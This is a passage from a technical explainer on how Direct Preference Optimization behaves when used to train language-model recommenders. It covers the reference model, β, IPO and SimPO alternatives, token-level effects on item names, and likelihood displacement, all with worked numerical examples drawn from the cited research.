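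The fourth row of the table shows a separate problem. Both items have dropped to 0.05, and the chosen one has lost half its probability, but the loss is the same as when both were at 0.12. This is because the loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio. If both probabilities fall but the rejected item's falls proportionally more, the loss decreases. The probability that the pair has lost goes to other items, which may or may not suit the user.

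*From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO follows SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fall during training, even as the margin between them grows. In a comparison on Reddit summaries, the chosen answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero without the SFT stage.

A property of averages partly explains this. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If SFT has matched the distribution of users' choices perfectly, new choices by similar users are like draws from the reference model, so any change DPO makes to that distribution must lower their average log-probability. Real SFT models are far from perfect, so DPO can still raise the probability of chosen items. But the more closely SFT has matched users' choices, the less DPO can raise that probability in general, and the more it has to widen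 margins by lowering the probability of rejected items.

### DPO and Bayesian Personalized Ranking

The DPO loss is the BPR loss with the implicit reward β ln(π/π_ref) as the score x_ui. Chen and colleagues use this connection to argue that DPO suits recommendation better than SFT alone, given BPR's long record in the field.

The two methods differ in what they do with the score afterwards. A BPR recommender ranks items by x_ui, the same quantity that it learned from the comparisons. A model trained with DPO learns from the implicit reward but ranks items by their probability π. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward shows how the two are related:

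ln π(y | x) = ln π_ref(y | x) + (implicit reward of y) / β

The final ranking thus combines what the model believed after SFT with a correction that it learned from the comparisons.

If the reference gives all N items the same probability, 1/N, its term is constant and cancels within every pair. The margin is then β ln(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)). In this case, ranking by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking by probability, and DPO is the same as BPR with β ln π as the score. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the implicit reward reveals absolute preference when the reference has no knowledge about recommendation and is approximately uniform.

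These two conditions are not quite the same, though. A language model that has never been trained on click logs still gives short, familiar titles a higher probability than long, obscure ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the reference is the SFT model, which has already been trained on recommendation data, so the implicit reward measures how much an item's log-probability has changed since SFT.

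For example, suppose DPO raises the probability of an obscure film from 0.0001 to 0.0003 and that of a user's likely favourite from 0.30 to 0.33. With β = 1, the obscure film has an implicit reward of 1.10 and the favourite only 0.10, although the favourite is still about a thousand times more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, from ranking accuracy, the share in which it has the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important because a deployed model generates answers from its probabilities.

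Applying both losses to the earlier pair shows how the reference changes training. The BPR columns use ln π as the score.

| Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | DPO weight | BPR loss | BPR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 1.099 | 0.67 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.405 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.223 | 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.33 |

At the start, BPR gives this misordered pair a weight of 0.67. It would give 0.33 to a pair that SFT had left in the right order, at 0.20 and 0.10, so the misordered pair gets twice the weight. DPO starts both pairs at 0.50. During training, it gives less weight to whichever pair has improved more since SFT, regardless of whether the model now ranks that pair correctly. This is an odd weighting for a method meant to correct the fine-tuned model's ranking.

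BPR guards against extreme solutions by penalizing large parameters. Rendle and colleagues derive this penalty from the assumption that the parameters are normally distributed around zero, which suits a model that starts with no knowledge of users or items. A fine-tuned language model already knows a lot, including how to write valid titles, and pulling its weights towards zero would destroy that knowledge. DPO instead uses a reference model to keep the trained model close to the SFT model.

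Tan and colleagues see the remaining gap between the likelihood margin and what users prefer as a basic weakness of recommenders trained this way. They warn that it makes reward hacking possible, in which the implicit reward keeps improving while the recommendations get worse.

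## The frozen reference model and the parameter β

In RLHF, the KL penalty limits reward hacking by keeping the model close to its starting point. DPO inherits the parameter β from that penalty, but the DPO loss contains no KL term, so β constrains the model less directly.

### What holds the other items in place

A KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, while the DPO loss for one pair uses the probabilities of only two. Chen and colleagues used 4,500 books from Goodreads, so the loss for a single pair omits 4,498 of them for that user's history. It has no term tying the probabilities of those books to the reference model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as an anchor that keeps updates within a controlled range.

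*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives a small example of the consequences. The reference model assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers, and all comparisons are between the first two. If the loss is lowest when the first answer is three times as likely as the second, then probabilities of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33 minimize it, but so do 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. The paper uses a different loss, described below, but the same holds for DPO because both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers.

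In practice, the other items stay near their old probabilities mainly because training starts from the reference model and is short. But titles share weights, so an update can change the probabilities of many more items than intended.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured such side effects in chat models. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the difference between its log-probability after DPO and under the reference. Most log-probabilities changed little, but a few changed enormously. A difference of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends a reply lost the most, so the models wrote longer replies. Constrained decoding would stop a recommender from generating text past the end of a title, but it wouldn't prevent similar shifts in tokens that many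 titles share.

What β does control is how far a preference of a given strength moves the ratio between two compared items. Let α be the share of users with history x who prefer the chosen item to the rejected one. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = α, and solving for the ratio gives a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove:

π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) = [ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

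If 75% of users prefer the chosen item, α/(1 − α) is 3. DPO should then multiply the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by about 1.25 when β is 5, by 3 when β is 1, by 9 when β is 0.5, and by 59,049 when β is 0.1.

### Correcting a pair that the reference has backwards

Suppose the reference gives the rejected item R times the probability of the chosen one. The margin is then

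m = β ln( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + β ln R

The two items tie when the first term is zero, which leaves m = β ln R. Putting this into the loss shows that the model ranks the chosen item first only when

L_DPO < ln( 1 + R^(−β) )

At that point, the weight σ(−m) on the pair's gradient is 1/(1 + R^β). The table shows both quantities for several values of R. Every pair starts DPO with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

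| R | Loss at the tie, β = 1 | Weight at the tie, β = 1 | Loss at the tie, β = 0.1 | Weight at the tie, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0.659 | 0.483 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.616 | 0.460 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.489 | 0.387 |

With R = 20 and β = 1, the pair's weight has dropped to less than a tenth of its starting value by the time the order changes. The BPR loss on ln π would instead start this pair at 0.95 and still give it 0.5 at the tie. (The DPO gradient also has a factor of β in front, but it is the same for all pairs, and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel it by rescaling their updates.)

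The falling weight makes large errors disproportionately slow to correct. If training could adjust the two log-probabilities directly in small steps, reaching a margin m would take a number of steps proportional to m + e^m − 1. With β = 1, a pair with R = 20 would need 13 times as many steps as a pair with R = 2, even though its gap in log-probability is only 4.3 times as large. With β = 0.1, it would need 4.6 times as many.

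More training doesn't always help either. By the formula for the optimum, the chosen item ends up ahead of the rejected one only if α/(1 − α) is greater than R^β. With R = 20 and β = 1, more than 95% of users must prefer the chosen item, while with β = 0.1 about 57% is enough. This threshold comes from the objective, which weighs the new comparisons against the reference model's probabilities.

A low loss guarantees only that most pairs have moved in the right direction since SFT. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on reward accuracy, the share of pairs that moved in the right direction, with ties counted as half. Reward accuracy falls short of its best achievable value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore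 lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The bound does not show which item in a pair ends up with the higher probability.

### How often DPO corrects the order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a public set of chat comparisons, with three random seeds per model. They tracked which of 1,000 training pairs the model ranked correctly. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, mainly because the model widened the gap between the responses in pairs it already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

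They also tested released chat models on comparisons that several people had rated, which let them estimate α for each pair and compute the accuracy of a perfectly trained model. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 42% of cases, while a perfectly trained model would do so in 99% at a middling value of β. Across four such models, the gap was between 19 and 59 percentage points. The low score is partly due to length, since preferred replies tend to be longer and each extra token lowers a reply's total probability. After a correction for length, Zephyr reached 54%, against an ideal of 98%.

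The ideal figures show that the optimum is mostly fine at the values of β considered. In practice, training stops far from that optimum because continuing would cause overfitting.

Evidence from recommenders supports this. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, which introduced DynamicPO, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, an earlier method that extends DPO to several rejected items per prompt. They measured how often a rejected item was at least as probable as the chosen one. This share rose from 6.3% to 7.6% during training, although the loss kept falling. The reference isn't the only possible cause, because DMPO averages over the rejected items. Hu and colleagues mainly attribute the rise to the large number of easy comparisons, but they trace this imbalance to SFT, which had already separated most of the pairs.

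Even a small share of misordered pairs can matter a great deal, because the 6 or 7% of rejected items that compete with the chosen one include the ones that are hard to distinguish from it.

Slow correction may also have a benefit. If the SFT model gives a rejected item 20 times the probability of the chosen one, the user may well have liked both but never come across the rejected item. In that case the rejected item is a false negative, and the reference model helps preserve its high probability. But it does the same for a real mistake of equal size, because the loss has no information to distinguish the two.

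### When the labels never conflict

The reference can also have too little influence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers where everyone prefers the first, so α is 1. The Bradley–Terry model can only produce a probability of 1 if the difference between the two rewards is infinite. In the formula above, α/(1 − α) is then infinite and stays infinite when raised to the power 1/β. The best policy therefore gives the second answer a probability of zero, however large β is.

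People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and a dataset contains three of their judgments, all three favour it about 51% of the time. A sample of one judgment is always unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that one person's choice should not be treated as a certain preference, and that estimating α properly takes more samples.

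RLHF is less exposed to this problem. A separate reward model trained on unanimous labels would also need infinite rewards to fit them exactly, but in practice developers regularize the model and it never fits them that closely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference, and that DPO loses this protection by leaving out the reward model.

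They demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 small updates, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to A at every strength of regularization they tried. The probability of an answer that never won a comparison also fell to almost zero. They note that this second case is much more common in real data, because when the set of possible answers is large and the dataset is small, many answers never win.

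### One recorded choice per history

Recommendation logs fit this description closely because they usually contain only one choice per history. All the training pairs for a prompt then have the same winner. A model with a separate set of probabilities for every history would therefore push the probabilities of all the rejected films towards zero, whatever the value of β.

Real models make similar predictions for similar histories, as they do in SFT, so some preference pairs from different users conflict. A film that loses in one user's pairs may win in the pairs of someone with similar taste, which makes α effectively less than 1. The effect is strongest for items that many people choose.

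There may be no such disagreement for rarely chosen items. Chen and colleagues train on about four fifths of their 6,031 Goodreads sequences. If each sequence supplies one chosen book and three random rejected ones, an average book is chosen about once and rejected about three times. Choices concentrate on popular books, so many others must only ever be rejected. For those books, the argument would hold even for a model that ignored the user's history, and DPO would shift probability from them to more popular titles.

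But the argument assumes training continues until the loss is fully minimized, and no one trains that long. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so in the simplified setting above, doubling the length of training eventually adds only about 0.7 to the margin.

With finite training, β still matters a lot. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 at any β, but reaching that margin changes the ratio between the two items' probabilities by a factor of 20 when β = 1 and by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, when β = 0.1. A low β thus lets the model move very far from the reference before the loss levels off. The constraint in a DPO recommender depends on β, the learning rate and the number of passes together, so a β that works with one training schedule may not work with another.

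### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. They start from a general objective that maximizes some function Ψ of the probability that an answer wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. IPO uses q itself, which never exceeds 1, so the penalty always keeps some influence. The resulting loss for one pair is

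L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

h = ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Here h is the DPO margin without the factor β, and τ controls the strength of the constraint, as β does in DPO. The loss is lowest at a fixed, finite value of h and rises if h increases beyond it. If two answers start out equally likely and the first is always preferred, IPO gives the first a probability of 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.993 when τ is 0.1. DPO would eventually give it a probability of 1 in both cases.

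When the reference model ranks a pair in the wrong order, IPO's fixed target may be too small to correct it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that if ln R is greater than 1/(2τ), a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly still ranks the pair wrongly. For R = 20, this happens whenever τ is above 0.167. At τ = 1, the rejected item would still be about 12 times as probable as the chosen one. DPO would eventually correct the pair if its label were unanimous. For IPO, Chen and colleagues suggest making the target depend on the reference model's error for each pair.

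IPO prevents overconfidence about a single click, but it can make mistakes in the SFT ranking permanent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers and left language models to future work.

### Choosing β

Chen and colleagues tested five values of β, from 0.1 to 5, on the LastFM music dataset. They used their own loss, S-DPO, with three rejected items per prompt. At low values, both HR@1 and the valid ratio dropped. The lower valid ratio means the model had begun to forget how to answer with one of the listed artists, a skill it learned during SFT. At very high values, it kept that skill but learned little about ranking. They chose β = 1 for their main experiments.

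That choice is based on one dataset and on lists of 21 candidates, most of which are easy to rule out. A β that works well on average in this test may still be too high for close comparisons, which are rare among random candidates and so hardly affect the average.

Chat models do best with much lower values of β. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 comparisons and scored their replies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares them with replies written by GPT-4. The table shows their results for a model based on Mistral 7B. The last two columns use held-out comparisons.

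| β | Benchmark score | Pairs ordered correctly by implicit reward | Pairs ordered correctly by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 barely changed accuracy measured by implicit reward, but it raised accuracy measured by probability by 21 percentage points. So the models had learned about the same amount from the comparisons at every β, and a high β mostly kept what they learned from changing the order of their probabilities. The score was highest at 0.01 and fell by almost a quarter at 0.005, even though more pairs were in the right order. The second model, based on Llama 2, did best at 0.02 and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

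Length probably explains much of the gap between a β of 0.01 for chat and 1 for recommendation. The margin adds up changes over all the tokens of an answer. A chat reply has hundreds of tokens and an item's title only a few, so the same average change per token produces a far larger log-ratio in chat. A β of 0.01 over 300 tokens has roughly the same effect as a β of 0.6 over five. The datasets, losses and learning rates also differ, so length can't be the whole explanation. Still, its effect suggests that recommender developers shouldn't copy the default of 0.1 from chat training without testing it.

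### Weakening or removing the reference

If the reference stands in the way of corrections, one option is to reduce its influence directly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues multiplied the reference's part of the margin by a factor γ:

m = β ln( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + γβ ln( π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference. Suppose the reference gives the rejected item 20 times the probability of the preferred one. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, that pair starts with a weight of 0.82, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO, and still has a weight of 0.18 when the model being trained gives both items equal probability. Pairs that SFT has already ordered correctly start below 0.5, so training concentrates on mistakes, as BPR does.

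They trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ between 0 and 2 and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Ranking accuracy and reply quality rose together while the model stayed close to the reference, but as it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and quality fell. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned in pretraining.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed the reference model and used β ln π as the reward, with each method at its best β.

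| Training | Benchmark score | Pairs ordered correctly by probability | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference, β = 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |

The version without a reference ordered more pairs correctly but wrote replies twice as long and scored lower. Its loss provably corresponds to an objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, which is equivalent to using a uniform distribution as the reference. For a chat model, a uniform distribution over all token strings is almost entirely nonsense, but for a recommender that can only name catalogue items, it amounts to picking an item at random, so removing the reference may do less harm. The model would still lose its protection against forgetting which items suit which users.

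Several methods replace the reference with another safeguard. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set amount:

L_SimPO = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l | x) − γ )

In this loss, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is the required lead, unrelated to the factor in the previous formula. The chosen answer's average log-probability overtakes the rejected answer's at the same loss value for every pair, however badly SFT ranked them. This doesn't fully determine the final ranking, because a model that generates titles ranks them by total rather than average log-probability. ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, also needs no reference model. It adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss, which combines the two training stages into one.

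Comparisons between these methods and DPO are inconsistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, treats as an open question why SimPO outperforms DPO despite being simpler. According to *Pre-DPO* (2025), SimPO can outperform DPO but trains less robustly. Badly tuned baselines explain some of the inconsistency. Liu and colleagues note that ORPO had beaten Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1. In a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7 on their benchmark, while their own DPO model reached 16.25 with β = 0.01. A recommender paper that reports a win over DPO at a single value of β may also have used a badly tuned baseline.

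### Updating or replacing the reference

Another approach, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* calls dynamic-reference DPO, uses the model from each round of training as the reference for the next. Each change of reference resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. If a pair was wrong by a factor of 20 and has improved to a factor of 4.5, the new round only has to correct what remains. In the simplified setting used earlier, with β = 1, one reset at the halfway point cuts the steps needed to reach a tie by more than half.

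The same reset also restores the training weight of pairs that the model already separates well. *Pre-DPO* warns that frequent updates weaken the reference's regularizing effect and make the weights of different examples more alike. The model can also drift far from the SFT model over several rounds, since each round only limits the distance from the previous round's model.

Recommender systems have a practical reason to update the reference model, because new items and clicks arrive constantly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes DPO's fixed reference as unsuitable for a system that learns continuously online. A reference frozen last month has no information about this week's videos, and the constraint to stay close to it would keep pulling the model back towards outdated tastes.

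The reference can also be a stronger model than the one being trained. Suppose the SFT model gives the chosen item a probability of 0.10 and the rejected item 0.20, while a stronger reference gives them 0.20 and 0.10. With β = 1, the margin starts at −1.39 and the pair's weight at 0.80. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the reference outperforms the current model. *Pre-DPO* uses this idea and reports that models trained with reference-free methods can serve as the reference for DPO.

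Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference model has to be similar to the model in training to help, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining data. Their model based on Mistral 7B improved from 16.25 to 20.25 with a better Mistral chat model as the reference, but scored only 15.37 with a much larger Llama 3 model, even though Llama 3 was the stronger of the two references on the benchmark. The model based on Llama 2 improved with Llama 3 and got worse with Mistral. With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times higher than before, which makes sense because staying close to a good model does less harm.

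### A separate β for each pair

A single β has to suit both pairs that the SFT model gets badly wrong and pairs that need no further training. Lowering β only for the difficult pairs would make them easier to correct without loosening the constraint for every pair.

Methods that adjust β during training exist for chat models, but they don't necessarily transfer to recommendation. When Hu and colleagues added the rule from one of them, β-DPO, to their own recommender, performance fell by 0.32%. They attribute the drop to differences between recommendation and chat data. In recommendation, each prompt has many rejected items, and dislike is inferred from missing clicks. Their replacement rule lowers β for rejected items that compete closely with the chosen one. These items are the most informative if the user really disliked them, but they are also the most likely to be false negatives. If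 they are, a lower β lets the model move further in the wrong direction.

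## Item names as strings of tokens

Even with a separate β for each pair, DPO treats an item's name as a single unit, although the model writes it one token at a time. Split by token, the margin is

m = β Σ ln( π(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / π_ref(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ) − β Σ ln( π(lₜ | x, l₁, …, lₜ₋₁) / π_ref(lₜ | x, l₁, …, lₜ₋₁) )

The first sum runs over the tokens w₁, w₂, … of the chosen title and the second over the tokens l₁, l₂, … of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the total, so an improvement of 2 lowers the loss by the same amount whether it occurs on the first token or the last, even though the first may rule out 99% of the catalogue and the last may only decide between two sequels.

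Li and colleagues argue that such a signal is too coarse for a large catalogue. They write that a few key tokens carry most of the meaning in ordinary text, while every token in an item's name affects which item the model reaches.

### Shared openings cancel

Suppose the chosen title is "Batman Begins", the rejected title is "Batman Returns", and each has two tokens. Both log-probabilities contain the term ln π(Batman | x), and the reference model's terms for that token match too. The subtraction removes all of them:

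m = β ln( π(Begins | x, Batman) / π_ref(Begins | x, Batman) ) − β ln( π(Returns | x, Batman) / π_ref(Returns | x, Batman) )

The first token's gradients cancel in the same way, so this pair doesn't train the model on when to write "Batman". If "Batman" has a probability of 0.01 for this user, DPO can raise the probability of "Begins" after it from 0.5 to 0.99, but the probability of the full title only rises from 0.005 to 0.0099. SFT on the same title would have a loss of 4.61 on the first token alone and would strongly raise that token's probability.

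The terms cancel exactly only up to the first difference between the titles. A word that appears in both titles after that follows different text in each, so its two terms generally differ. Training on "Begins" can also change the probability of "Batman" through shared weights.

The cancellation makes sense for a single comparison, because preferring one Batman film to another doesn't show whether the user would rather watch *Fargo*. But a recommender generates a title word by word, so it has to choose the first word before it can choose the second.

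The same happens with semantic IDs. Comparing (10, 21, 35) with (10, 21, 40) trains only the third token. If items were spread evenly over 256 first codes, only one in 256 random pairs would share the first code. Random rejected items therefore nearly always train the first token, while very similar ones train only the last.

Early tokens matter even more when the system uses beam search. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *APAO*, point out that an item reaches the final list only if its opening tokens rank among the top K candidates at every step. Suppose ten films in a series share a first word and each have a probability of 0.03, while a stand-alone film with a different first word has a probability of 0.20. The shared first word has a probability of 0.30, so a search with K = 1 discards the stand-alone film at the first step, even though it is the most probable film.

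Yu and colleagues trained two small models, each with about ten million parameters, on four datasets in which each item was represented by a four-token code. Adding a DPO stage after ordinary training lowered Recall@10 (equal to HR@10 here) in seven of eight comparisons. On Amazon beauty products, it fell from 0.0516 to 0.0364 for the model with a Llama architecture. The rejected items were random, so shared opening tokens can explain little of these declines.

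Their own method keeps the SFT loss and adds a loss for each prefix of the correct item's code, from the first token alone to the complete code. One version compares these prefixes with those of 100 random items. The other uses no rejected items and repeats the SFT loss on each prefix. Both versions give more weight to the prefix that currently has the highest loss.

On the beauty data, Recall@10 was 0.0548 with comparisons and 0.0564 without them. If the four openings had equal weights, the added loss in the version without comparisons would put 52% of its weight on the first token and 6% on the last. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving early tokens more weight in training, which doesn't require comparisons.

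### When an early token ends the learning

If two names differ from the first token on, no tokens cancel, but they all share the weight σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start of DPO and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The first tokens alone can produce a margin of 5. With β = 1, this happens when the probability of the chosen item's first token rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of the rejected item's first token falls from 0.05 to 0.0007.

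Suppose the chosen item has the code (10, 21, 35). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up each token's logit when β = 1.

| Token | Probability | SFT | DPO at m = 0 | DPO at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.006 |

The third token still needs the most training. SFT would keep raising its probability, because the size of SFT's update for a token depends only on that token's own probability. DPO has almost stopped raising it, because the first token already separates the two items. The model has learned that the user wants something from group 10, but not which product.

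Other pairs with smaller margins keep changing the same weights, so the model as a whole keeps learning. The argument also comes from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not measure gradients token by token in a DPO recommender. In principle, mixing random and similar rejected items would train both early and late tokens, but the similar items are the most likely to cause another problem.

### How the chosen item can lose probability

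As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall while both items lose probability. Suppose the chosen item in that example drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected item from 0.20 to 0.02. With β = 1, the margin is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 = 1.61, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The model now ranks the two items correctly, but the user's choice is half as likely as before, and the 0.23 of probability the pair lost has gone to other items.

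Researchers first studied this effect in general language models. In early 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. They suspected that the effect came from pairs of answers that differ in only a few characters or words.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for an explanation in the gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's ratio of current to reference probability. In the example above, these ratios are 0.5 for the chosen item and 0.1 for the rejected one, so the loss is five times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected item's ratio. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

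Their analysis is purely theoretical, and the imbalance depends on the choice of variable, since the two derivatives are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log-probabilities. In the simplified case where every title is a single token with its own logit, a small DPO step raises the chosen item's logit by δ and lowers the rejected item's by δ. This changes the chosen item's log-probability by about δ(1 − π_w + π_l), which is always positive, where π_w and π_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected items. The chosen item can lose probability only if the model connects the items in some way, as real models do through shared weights.

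### Why similar items are most at risk

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability and traces it to how models represent tokens. A language model converts the prompt into a vector h, then computes each token's logit as the dot product of h with that token's vector. When the two answers are single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so the move raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in the remaining direction.

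To see how this could affect recommendations, suppose each film is one token with a fixed vector of two entries, one for crime and one for comedy. The chosen film is a crime story with some humour, (3, 1), the rejected film is a plain crime story, (3, 0), and a third film is a pure comedy, (0, 4). The difference between the first two is (0, 1), so DPO moves h towards comedy. A step of size 1 raises the chosen film's logit by 1 and the pure comedy's by 4.

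| Distance moved | Chosen | Rejected | Pure comedy | DPO loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.410 | 0.136 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.383 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.765 | 0.313 |

The chosen film becomes slightly more probable at first and then loses most of its probability, while the training loss falls throughout. The model ends up recommending a comedy to someone who picked one crime film over another.

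Razin and colleagues produced the effect in real models with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. The effect also appeared without an SFT stage and with IPO instead of DPO.

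It can also do practical damage. After DPO training meant to make a Llama 3 chat model refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals.

To find the pairs responsible, they defined a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, H_l is the same for the rejected answer, and ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ is their dot product. A higher score means more similar answers. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested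 as the cause, did not predict this loss.

The two Batman titles differ only in the last token, so the model predicts both from the same internal vectors. H_w then equals H_l and the score is 0, the same as for an answer compared with itself. By this measure, two item names with a long shared opening are very similar. Such pairs would not necessarily do harm, because the probability may move to another film the user would like.

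Razin and colleagues' most effective fix was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, which raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Filtering a recommender's data this way would discard most of the close comparisons that could teach it fine distinctions. Adding an SFT term keeps those comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' SPRec similarly includes an SFT step in each round of training.

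### Later measurements and repairs

The fall isn't confined to training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen answers also falls on held-out test data.

Longer training tends to make it worse. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers gained probability at first, then lost it to answers that appeared in no pair. They attribute this to the gradient on a rejected answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. By their formula, this growth occurs only if β is below 1. At β = 1, which Chen and colleagues use for recommendation, the gradient stays finite unless the chosen item's probability also approaches zero.

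Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked the probabilities of individual summaries while training a Llama 3 chat model with DPO on Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four.

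The same DPO loss also provably follows from an objective that penalizes changes only for answers in the training pairs, so the loss doesn't tie other answers to the reference model.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides each answer's β by its ratio of current to reference probability. If a chosen answer falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles. With this loss, only 4.21% of the chosen summaries that became less probable in the first pass continued to do so, and the model still beat the original 51.0% of the time after four passes.

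SquaredPO also reaches large margins after much smaller changes in probability. With β = 1 and the chosen item's probability unchanged, the margin reaches 5 when the rejected item falls to 27% of its reference probability, compared with 0.7% in DPO. This limits how far training suppresses the rejected item, but the early tokens of an item name could then produce a large margin and end the learning even sooner. Pipano and colleagues did not test recommenders.

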